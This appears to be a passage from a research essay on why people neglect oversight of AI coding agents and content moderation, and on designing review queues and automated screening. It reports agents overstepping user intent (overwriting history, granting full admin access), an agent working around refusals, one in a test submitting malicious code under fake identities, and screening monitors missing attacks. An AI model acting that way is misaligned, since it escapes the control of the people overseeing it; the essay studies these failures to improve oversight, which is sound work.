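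Experienced users don't seem to stop supervising. New Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). They may have found that watching for trouble works better than approving each step, which fits justified trust better than a dislike of reviewing.

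### The automated check that replaced the prompts

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. Cursor, which makes a competing coding agent, has introduced a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, cite approval fatigue as the reason, as Anthropic does.

According to Anthropic's engineering article, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. For riskier actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs on the side of blocking. If the result is to block, the model checks the action again with more reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

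A check can catch every dangerous action by blocking everything, so its false alarms matter too. Anthropic didn't report false alarms for the experiment with paid testers, but in earlier tests auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. However, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change to the code doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

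Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison (2026), an independent commentator on coding tools, considers auto mode better than constant requests for approval but notes that it would let 11 percent of dangerous commands through. Willison also wants more independent evidence that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

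Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it prevented no more harm.

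Auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then something may already have gone wrong, so users have more reason to read the approval prompts, but they may also have had less practice at spotting a dangerous command.

### Why practitioners say they stop reading

Salerno and colleagues' survey suggests that many practitioners know they don't read everything. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve them by default. On another question, 70 percent said they pay close attention to permissions. Some people apparently count skimming as close attention, which is a reason to treat such answers cautiously.

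The practitioners interviewed read less for several reasons. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly, which sounds like habituation. Another was under time pressure, with three hours to deliver something, and said, "I'm not going to read anything." This practitioner relied on testing whether the result worked, which is still a check of sorts. Others pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times, and their trust is justified if the new tasks resemble the old ones.

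Another practitioner reported that after they refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals, so denying a request may not achieve anything. In the models of when checking is worth the effort, careful reading is less worthwhile if a denial doesn't prevent the harm, even when the reading isn't unpleasant.

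In the survey, 42 percent of respondents said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. A single answer covered all three reasons, so this result doesn't separate them. None of the reported answers named boredom, so the survey can't show how common it is.

Wu and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they asked the same people about reviewing code and approving actions. They surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Yet 61 percent of them often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, as did 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

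Of all the supervision tasks, developers most often rated understanding and reviewing unfamiliar code as very demanding. Many of them still did it carefully while giving much easier permission prompts little attention, which a general dislike of mental effort doesn't explain well. They may think that code matters more because it stays in the product, although a command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving any trace in the code. Prompts may also be easier to skip because they are duller. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without close review, perhaps because inspecting changes shows them something concrete.

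Seventy percent of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain the lack of close review either. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven types of action. High stakes therefore don't seem to make people reliably careful, though these developers may rely on other safeguards.

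Wu and colleagues' survey also contains limited evidence for a link between unpleasant work and poor checking. Developers who found certain supervision tasks more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand. But demanding work isn't necessarily disliked, and hard-to-understand code would cause both answers. Most respondents (72 percent) said agents had made coding more enjoyable. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work tended to report less satisfaction, but the correlation was only 0.34.

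### Code review over seven months

Software teams usually review code before adding it to a project. An agent or a person submits the proposed change as a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether people become more lenient as they review more pull requests from AI agents. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months of 2025, on public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity.

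Yu and colleagues divided the reviews into ten equal groups, from reviewers' earliest to their latest. Approval rose from 27.9 percent in the first group to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Overall, 52 percent of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less approving.

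Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues treat this as a sign that reviewers were making less effort, which they take as evidence of habituation rather than justified trust. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before.

The fall in comments is weaker evidence of declining attention than it seems, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve code. Suppose reviewers never comment on particular lines when they approve a pull request, and average 1.4 line comments when they don't approve it. With approval at 27.9 percent, the overall average would be 1.01 comments. With approval at 42.4 percent, it would be 0.81, very close to the actual figure. Real reviewers do sometimes comment on code they approve, but the example shows that rising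 approval could account for most of the fall without any loss of attention. If the agents were writing better code, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers worked as hard as ever.

The agents may well have improved, since developers updated all four main ones during 2025. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, but they did check some other explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient with everyone. In the same projects, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July, while approval of people's fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Better agents would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers growing used to agents' work.

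Reviewers' own experience predicted approval better than the calendar date. This is some evidence against the view that approval rose mainly because agents improved, since a new version would affect experienced and inexperienced reviewers at the same time. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's experience grows over time. With experience, people who both assign work to an agent and review it may also learn to write better instructions. They would then receive better code and be right to approve more of it.

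The median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. A growing backlog could explain the delay and might also make reviewers read faster. But reviewers might equally have put off the work because it was dull. Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation, but say they can't rule out justified trust.

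Their sample also leaves out many of the people who might dislike the work most. They included only reviewers with at least ten reviews of agents' pull requests, so anyone who tried a few and gave up is missing. A reviewer on a public project may be able to leave the work to someone else, whereas an employee may have to keep approving things.

Eye-tracking can measure attention more directly than approvals or comments can. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Close review can stop serious harm. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in July 2026 a human maintainer caught malicious code that an agent had submitted to an open-source project during an AISI test. The maintainer refused the code even though the agent used fake identities to press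 for approval.

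## Trials of remedies

Researchers have found ways to make checking less unpleasant and ways to make it more accurate, but little evidence that any remedy does both. Trials of remedies for distress usually measure whether moderators feel better and remain as accurate. They rarely measure whether people who feel better then check more, which should happen if overseer aversion reduces checking.

### Blurred and grey images

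Blurring hides an image's details, while greyscale removes its colour, including the red of blood. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) had online workers each sort nine images as sexual, graphic or safe, using one of six screens. One screen showed the images normally, and two applied a fixed blur, one medium and one strong. The other three started with a strong blur, and each had a different way to reduce it: using a slider, clicking on small areas, or hovering the mouse over an area to clear it temporarily.

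Compared with normal images, a fixed medium blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a strong one by 27. Accuracy with the adjustable blurs was about the same as with normal images. Workers with the slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw normal images, but no fewer negative ones. Among workers who could adjust the blur by hovering, 18 percent said a job like this would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 percent of those who saw normal images.

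Adjustable blur therefore improved some feelings but left checking unchanged. The groups were small, though. Judging by the percentages, seven of the 38 people who could hover expected the work to be exhausting, compared with 12 of the 30 who saw normal images. They were imagining a whole job after seeing nine images. The slider let workers remove the blur completely, so their better mood may have come from having control rather than from seeing less.

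Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images on working moderators at Google. The moderators reviewed normal images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, while negative feelings didn't clearly change with either. According to Das and colleagues, the moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively in greyscale. But everyone had seen normal images first and could guess what the change was for, so the improvement with greyscale may have come from hoping it would help or from an easier two weeks of work.

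Das and colleagues recommend hovering to reveal a blurred image as the best of their designs. The Google moderators could also do this, yet they found the blur irritating. Hovering may feel novel over nine images but become annoying over two weeks, in which case a remedy for distress would make the work more tedious.

Researchers at Flinders University in Australia ran two larger experiments, published in 2026, and found no benefit from blurring images or showing them in greyscale. In the first, they randomly assigned 309 people to moderate normal, blurred or greyscale images, most of them disturbing. Afterwards the participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. The three groups didn't clearly differ in anxiety, mood or the number of these intrusive memories.

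In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. Only 14 percent chose blur and 16 percent greyscale, and half of those who chose normal images said they wanted to judge them accurately. The people who chose altered images had about as many intrusive memories as the others but found them more distressing. People who are more easily upset may have been more likely to choose altered images, so the format may not have caused the extra distress.

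The researchers suggest that altered images didn't help because viewers imagine what they can't see. Someone shown a blurred figure on the ground may picture a corpse when the person is only asleep. Participants who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details. But in the second experiment, people who had seen normal images reported clearer mental images of them afterwards than people who had seen altered ones. Imagination apparently didn't supply all the missing detail, and the experiments weren't designed to test whether it explains the result.

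Participants in each format recognised an average of 13.4 to 13.7 of the 14 clearest violations. This is weak evidence that blur doesn't impair checking, because the researchers excluded participants who missed more than three of the 14. Before the experiments, they had also replaced images that people couldn't identify when blurred, or reduced the blur.

The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Das and colleagues found changes in positive feelings, as did Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, but neither team found a clear fall in negative mood. These trials provide no good evidence that blur or greyscale will make moderators less anxious or reduce their intrusive memories.

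### Softened words and cartoon crashes

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to text. Eighty people moderated 100 comments for an invented news site, half of them hateful. Some saw the original comments. Others saw comments with the targeted group covered by a grey box, the offensive phrases rewritten in milder language, or both changes and the option of clicking to see the original.

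All four groups felt worse and more tired afterwards, by similar amounts. Yet 75 percent of those asked about the milder wording agreed that it protected their wellbeing. There was a similar mismatch in the Flinders experiments, where 68 percent of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less upsetting or otherwise reduced their impact. A company that asks moderators whether such a tool helps may therefore overestimate its benefit.

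The softened text didn't clearly affect checking either. Average accuracy was between 75 and 80 percent in every group. People with both changes and the option to reveal the original caught 71 percent of the hateful comments, compared with 62 percent for people who saw only originals. But each group had 20 people, and individual scores among those who saw originals ranged from 5 to 98 percent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe. On a platform that removes only severe abuse, a moderator might therefore let through a comment that the software had made sound milder.

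*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) compared six remedies. In the study, 280 online workers watched ten videos of car crashes and answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars. They rated ten negative feelings before and after.

| What workers saw | Negative feelings that clearly rose, out of 10 | Average correct answers, out of 30 |
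|---|---|---|
| Normal videos | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blurred videos | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale videos | 6 | 21.1 |
| Videos turned into cartoons | 0 | 13.2 |
| Normal videos, with text about the purpose of the work | 9 | 22.5 |
| Normal videos, with a short film about the purpose of the work | 6 | 22.9 |
| Normal videos, with pleasant videos in between | 1 | 21.1 |

Workers who used the cartoon filter showed no clear rise in negative feelings, but they gave about 40% fewer correct answers. Presumably they were less upset because they could see less of the crash, which also made the cars harder to count. An employer who measured only distress would have picked the filter as the best remedy.

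The pleasant videos, of things like landscapes and baby animals, did almost as well for mood, and the small loss of accuracy could be due to chance. However, workers watched the last pleasant video after the last crash, just before they rated their feelings, so their ratings may reflect the video rather than the review work. Lee and colleagues also compared each group's feelings before and after, without testing whether the changes differed between groups. With 40 people in each group, the gap between six feelings and one is less reliable than it looks.

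Cook's trial with experienced moderators was less encouraging. Some moderators saw pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes during breaks, but Cook reports that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled most of the effect. Pleasant interruptions may briefly improve a newcomer's mood, but neither trial showed that they improve checking.

### Counselling and support from colleagues

Surveys link support from colleagues to lower distress among moderators, but they can't show that the support caused it. Randomised trials can test this, and trials in other groups show that support doesn't always protect people. One common practice is to have people talk through a traumatic event in a single session soon afterwards. A 2002 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found that these sessions didn't prevent PTSD. In one of the trials it covered, people who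 had the session were more likely to have PTSD a year later. Describing the event in detail may expose people to it again.

Peer support has a better reputation, but a trial in Britain's Royal Navy found no clear benefit to mental health. Neil Greenberg's group randomly assigned 12 warships either to continue as usual or to adopt Trauma Risk Management, a programme that trains ordinary crew members to notice distress in colleagues and encourage them to get help. A warship is very different from a moderation office, where people may see disturbing material every day instead of once in a deployment.

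Counselling seems to work much better as a treatment than as a precaution. Many randomised trials have found that several weeks of trauma-focused therapy reduce symptoms in many people who already have PTSD. Employers therefore have good reason to give moderators access to proper treatment, whether or not it improves their accuracy. The trials of debriefing, peer support and therapy measured health, so they don't show whether support makes moderators check more carefully. Support could also affect checking without changing how anyone feels, for example when a colleague takes over an image that a moderator can't bear to look at.

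### Planted weapons in baggage

Airports have long used planted test items in a system called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report it see a message that the threat was artificial, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed one. The system measures screeners' performance, gives them feedback and shows them threats more often.

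Airport records make it hard to tell whether the planted images also help screeners catch real weapons. A weapon that gets through usually leaves no record, so an airport can count misses only on planted images or when undercover testers carry dummy weapons. Screeners who improve on planted images may have become more attentive, or they may have learned what the software's pictures look like.

In laboratory experiments in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe's group had volunteers search simulated baggage for rare weapons and tried several ways to reduce the number they missed. Most failed, but short periods of retraining worked. During retraining, weapons were common and the volunteers learned immediately whether each answer was right. Afterwards they missed fewer rare weapons, even though the feedback had stopped.

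The retraining improved checking by getting people to report a weapon on less evidence. It didn't make them better at telling weapons from harmless objects, so they would also have raised more false alarms. That tradeoff is reasonable at an airport, where a false alarm means opening a suitcase. It would be less reasonable for an AI agent whose user has to investigate every false alarm, since users already turn off prompts that interrupt them too often.

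The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether planted images make searching less tedious. Occasionally finding something might make the work more interesting, but being told about a miss might make it more stressful. If planted images work mainly by changing expectations, they could help as much when people don't mind the work as when they hate it.

### Breaks and rotation

Evidence on short breaks is mixed. In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that volunteers doing a long, dull monitoring task kept up their performance if they switched briefly to another task twice. William Helton and Paul Russell didn't get the same result in a similar experiment. In a later experiment, they found that a complete rest restored detection better than a change of task did.

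That later result fits tiredness better than boredom, since a change of task should relieve boredom too. But the volunteers still had to work during the change, and may have found the new task boring as well. Rest improved checking in these experiments, but people reviewing text that stays on the screen can already pause whenever they like, so it is uncertain how much it would help them.

Letting people choose their own breaks improved feelings in the small study of airport screeners, but had no visible effect on checking.

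Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino studied rotation between tasks using a Japanese bank's records of people processing home loan applications. Within a single day, people worked faster if they stuck to one task, but over several days they worked faster if they had done a variety. The bank hadn't assigned tasks at random, so better workers may have received more varied work. More importantly, the researchers measured speed, and a reviewer can process an application faster by reading less of it. The records are evidence that rotation may increase the quantity of work, but they don't show how it affects quality.

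Rotation could also help moderators by reducing how often each person sees the worst material. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, daily exposure was associated with more distress, while weekly exposure differed little from rarer exposure. If exposure caused the difference, exposing everyone one day a week might cause less total distress than exposing a few people five days a week. However, people with less practice would then be doing some of the work.

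### Telling workers what the task is for

Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner tested how meaning affects tedious work in a field experiment published in 2013. They hired about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label cells in medical images. They told one group that the cells were tumour cells and that the labels would help medical researchers. They gave two other groups no explanation, but told one of these that they would throw the labels away.

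People who knew the purpose of the work were more likely to take part and labelled more images than people given no explanation, but their labels weren't clearly better. People who expected their work to be thrown away labelled about as many images as the group given no explanation, but less accurately.

Overseers usually have a fixed queue. Motivation to do more items helps with recruiting and keeping staff, but reviewers can approve items quickly without reading them. Employers may gain more by making sure that reviews have consequences than by telling reviewers how important the work is. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who couldn't tell whether an agent respected refusals. That situation is closer to having one's labels thrown away than to labeling images for cancer researchers.

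The car-crash trial also found no clear gain in accuracy from explaining the purpose. Workers who read that their answers would help prevent accidents got 22.5 of the 30 questions right, almost the same as those who read nothing. Nine of the ten negative feelings measured clearly rose in the first group, compared with six in the second. The difference may be due to chance, but a reminder that people get hurt in real crashes could also make the videos harder to watch. A sense of purpose may make people more willing to do disturbing work without making it less upsetting.

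### Letting AI decide the cases it is confident about

A more drastic remedy for tedium is to give people fewer cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used a fact-checking experiment to work out which cases people should keep. In its first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true, as about two-thirds were. For each statement, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for instance, about 80 percent of the statements given a probability of 80 percent were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

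People spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave even odds. This wasn't necessarily careless, because there is less to find out when a well-calibrated AI gives a confident estimate. The experiment doesn't suggest that people were avoiding unpleasant work, because they had no reason to find these statements nastier or duller to check than the others.

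The lost effort also did little damage. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have reached the right answer from their own research alone. Showing people the AI's estimate lowered that rate by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false.

Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time. According to Agarwal and colleagues, participants would have been 1.7 points more accurate if they had given their own research its proper weight, but only 0.1 points more accurate if they had done the same for the AI. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident but still overruled it too often, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

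The researchers compared the AI's accuracy with people's at each level of confidence to decide which cases to automate. If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, its best guess is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when that probability is higher than the share of such statements that people judge correctly after seeing its estimate. At x = 0.5, the AI would be right half the time, while people were right 62 percent of the time, so a person should decide. At x = 0.81, the AI would be right 81 percent of the time and people about 79 percent, so the AI should decide. The best policy sent statements with x between 0.33 and 0.69 to people and automated the rest.

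They then tested this policy and four others with about 2,000 new participants. The table also shows the AI's accuracy when it worked alone. The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
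| People, with one of three rough estimates from the AI | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The best policy was 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help, and it took less than half the human time. Most of the improvement came from replacing people in the cases where they did worse than the machine. The study didn't measure how people felt. They would have had fewer statements to judge, but all of those would have been uncertain, which could make the work more interesting or more tiring.

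People add less to accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4o, then used its results to predict the outcome with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from 2026. With web access, the newer model classified 86.4 percent of statements correctly on its own. The best policy would still send 13.9 percent of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Having people make every decision with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given estimate as they did in 2024, but they may now defer more to AI.

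The policy doesn't transfer directly to dangerous actions by AI agents, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a well-calibrated checker gives each of 1,000 actions a 99 percent chance of being safe. About ten are dangerous, and if the checker decides alone, all ten go ahead without human review. That may be acceptable if each one misplaces a file and unacceptable if one deletes a company's records. Human review could be worth the effort even if people caught only a few of the ten. The same choice arises when Anthropic's auto mode lets an action through without asking.

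The policy also depends on calibration. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the AI's estimates because they had tens of thousands of statements with known answers. A company supervising a new agent may have very few confirmed examples of serious faults, so it may not be able to tell reliably whether "99 percent safe" means one dangerous action in a hundred or one in ten.

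## Designing review that people will carry out

A company can ask people for fewer checks on an AI agent, make each one easier, and find out whether they did it, even if it can't make every check pleasant. Nobody has tried a complete procedure of this kind on people who oversee agents. In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the step on people doing checks and measured how well they checked. "Inferred" means the step follows from other evidence, and "proposed" means someone recommends it without having tried it.

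| Step | Status | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which checks need a person | Tested on fact-checking, inferred for agents | Accuracy rose when people judged only the uncertain cases |
| Cut the number of checks | Inferred | Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
| Make each request readable | Tested in short sessions | Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the context |
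| Spread distressing items across staff | Inferred | Moderators with daily exposure reported the most distress |
| Cap the length of a sitting | Inferred | Food inspectors recorded less as their hours added up |
| Make it cheap to report a fault | Tested in auditing, inferred for agents | Junior auditors questioned older managers more when they could use email |
| Measure detection with planted faults | Tested as a measure, inferred as a way to improve checking | Airports and one experiment on coding agents have used them |
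| Keep reviewers in practice | Proposed | Researchers recommend regular exercises without AI |

### Deciding which checks need a person

If an agent works in a sandbox and can't reach anything valuable, most of its actions don't need approval. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A company can also forbid some actions. In auto mode, a model screens the agent's actions, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

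Some actions are difficult to oversee because they are usually fine but occasionally disastrous. Singapore convened AI researchers, companies and government institutes in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries then set out shared practices for managing agents. They concluded that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them, so companies should instead have people decide at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People might approve some actions one by one, watch others live, and review the rest in batches or with an AI's help. Singapore's government framework lists four grounds for requiring approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

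Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that companies specify what an agent may do without approval and have software check anything that doesn't require judgement.

The Singapore contributors would also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible, but a short clean record is weak evidence about rare harm. Under the statistical rule of three, if something hasn't happened in n tries, its highest plausible rate is about 3/n. An agent with 1,000 actions and no known harm could therefore be causing harm in about three of every thousand actions. This estimate also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm, and approvals given without reading are no evidence of that.

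### An illustrative queue of 2,000 actions

Suppose a team's agents propose 2,000 actions a day, four of them harmful. The team could have people approve all 2,000, or it could use screening software to select 100 for people to review and let the other 1,900 go ahead. The team and its numbers are invented, except for figures from named studies.

Let s be the share of harmful actions that the software selects, and d the share of those that reviewers detect. Reviewers of the short queue catch 4 × s × d harmful actions a day. Reviewers of the full queue catch 4 × D, where D is the share they detect. Reviewing the short queue therefore catches more harmful actions whenever s × d is greater than D.

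| Share of harmful actions selected (s) | Caught per day if reviewers detect 20% | If they detect 50% | If they detect 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Anthropic's paid testers blocked about 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. At that rate, people reviewing all 2,000 actions would catch one harmful action every five days, and every combination in the table does at least as well. At 15 percent, close to the testers' overall rate, they would catch 0.6 a day. To catch more than that from a short queue containing only a quarter of the harmful actions, reviewers would need to detect more than 60 percent of those in the queue. If people detected half of the harmful actions in the full queue, they would catch two a day. The only short queues in the table that beat that contain at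 least 75 percent of the harmful actions (s) and have reviewers who detect 80 percent of those (d).

The case for the short queue depends on people checking it better than the full one, because it can't contain more harmful actions. They would certainly have more time for each action. At eight seconds a request, the pace of Yan's participants, the full queue takes about four and a half hours, which would allow 160 seconds for each of the short queue's 100 actions. At 33 seconds, the median for Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the most helpful display, the full queue would take over 18 hours and the short one 55 minutes.

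Harmful actions would also be less rare in the short queue, at one in 33 if the software selects three of the four, compared with one in 500 in the full queue. This should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Splitting the full queue among 40 people would give each person only 50 actions, but the rate of harmful actions would still be one in 500. Nobody has compared a long and a short queue of real agent actions, so we don't know how much better people would check the short one.

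The software has to select much better than chance. A random 100 actions would contain 5 percent of the harmful ones, so even perfect reviewers would catch only one every five days. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving company, in which a small model approved routine actions about 90 percent of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. In the example, the same approval rate would leave people with about 200 actions a day.

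The team could also have the software refuse all 100 selected actions. With s at 75 percent, this would stop three harmful actions a day, twice as many as reviewers who detect half of them, but it would also stop 97 harmless ones. The reviewers are there mainly to let the harmless actions through, and each harmful action they approve is one the software would otherwise have stopped. If a refusal does little harm, perhaps because the agent can find a safer way to do the same thing, no person needs to review the action. Reviewers' time is better spent on actions where a mistaken refusal would delay important work.

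### Blind spots and lack of practice

With s at 75 percent, one harmful action a day goes ahead without anyone seeing it, and it may be of a kind that the software always misses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI judge can make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates, or agree with it too readily. Suppose an agent treats a request to "tidy the database" as permission to delete old customer records. A screening model built on the same language model may interpret the request the same way and allow the deletion. Reviewers who see only the selected actions could not object. If the developer also trains the agent on the judge's scores, training may favour the actions that the judge wrongly passes.

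A company can't simply take s from a developer's published figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed a larger share of dangerous actions than the 17 percent Anthropic had reported, particularly because it didn't check file edits. Those tasks were probably harder than ordinary work, but selection can fail completely on hard cases. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, Turan's screening model could catch every dangerous one only by flagging practically every harmless one too.

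There may be no single correct set of actions for the software to select. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. As the cautious reviewer, it labelled 45 actions safe, and as the pragmatic one, 87. Real reviewers may disagree more or less, but a team still has to decide how much risk it accepts before it can judge whether the software selected the right actions.

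Outside testing can find some blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some that auto mode had missed. After Anthropic improved the screening, the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Among attacks Apollo had kept secret, the improved screening caught about half of those previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those previously caught. A second screen using fixed rules or a different developer's model might miss different things, but this is an inference.

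People who see little ordinary work may also get worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she described as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises in which people do the underlying task without AI. The team in the example could also add 20 random unselected actions to the day's queue, which would take about 11 minutes at 33 seconds each. This would keep reviewers familiar with routine actions, but it would add some tedium and rarely find the software's mistakes. With one harmful action among 1,900 each day, a sample of 20 would include it about once in 95 days.

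### Requests people can understand

Reviewers need to see what an action would do in context, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers could with the fuller displays. In a case from Anthropic's staff, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. An approval request that showed the access the person asked for next to the access the role would grant could let a reviewer see the mismatch without understanding the command.

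Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work before showing all its changes together. A reviewer can then judge related actions as a whole, but only after they have happened, so this suits reversible work. Reid and colleagues recommend that when several agents pass work to one another, each handover follow a standard form giving the objective, sender, receiver and task. They also recommend giving reviewers tools to search, group and summarise the logs. A summary can leave out a fault, so someone should compare a sample of summaries with the raw records, as Mitchell and colleagues propose.

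Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately making some approvals harder. A reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These measures mainly target automation bias, and they could make overseer aversion worse. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may like systems less when those systems reduce over-reliance. A person who has to answer the same question 100 times a day will probably start pasting in the same answer, so it makes more sense to use these measures only for the few riskiest actions of the day.

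### Sharing out the unpleasant work

If the queue includes disturbing material, the same person shouldn't review it every day. As a rough estimate from Spence and DeMarco's survey, a team with one daily reviewer and four people who rarely see such material would average about 13.2 on the survey's distress scale, compared with 12.7 if each of the five took one day a week. The average hardly changes, but nobody would be left with the score of 16.9 typical of daily exposure. This estimate assumes that exposure caused the differences in distress, and it is a further inference that reviewers would check better as a result.

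Reviewers need to be able to openly decline an item they can't face, or they may guess without looking at it. They also need to be able to mark an item "not reviewed" when time runs out, and the action should then stay blocked. If the software approved whatever was left at the end of the day, running out of time would have the same effect as approving those items unread.

No good evidence supports a particular limit on the length of a sitting, since long spells seemed to affect food inspectors more than mammogram readers. At 33 seconds an action, dividing the 100 actions into four sittings would make each sitting about 14 minutes long, which is an easy precaution even if it does little good. The last sitting shouldn't start just before people go home. For high-stakes or long-running work, Mitchell and colleagues propose compulsory breaks and shifts, so that no one person has to watch throughout.

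Critics of moderation work object that such changes improve the queue while leaving workers badly paid and easy to dismiss, and they want better pay and contracts first. The surveys partly support them, especially on contracts. Someone who could lose their job for skipping an item won't use the skip button, however convenient it is. Higher pay alone may not reduce distress, judging by Gauthier and colleagues' comparison of American and international moderators. Where workers fear dismissal, secure employment probably has to come first, because the other steps depend on people admitting what they haven't checked. The objection applies less to software developers who approve their own agents' commands.

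### Making faults cheap to report

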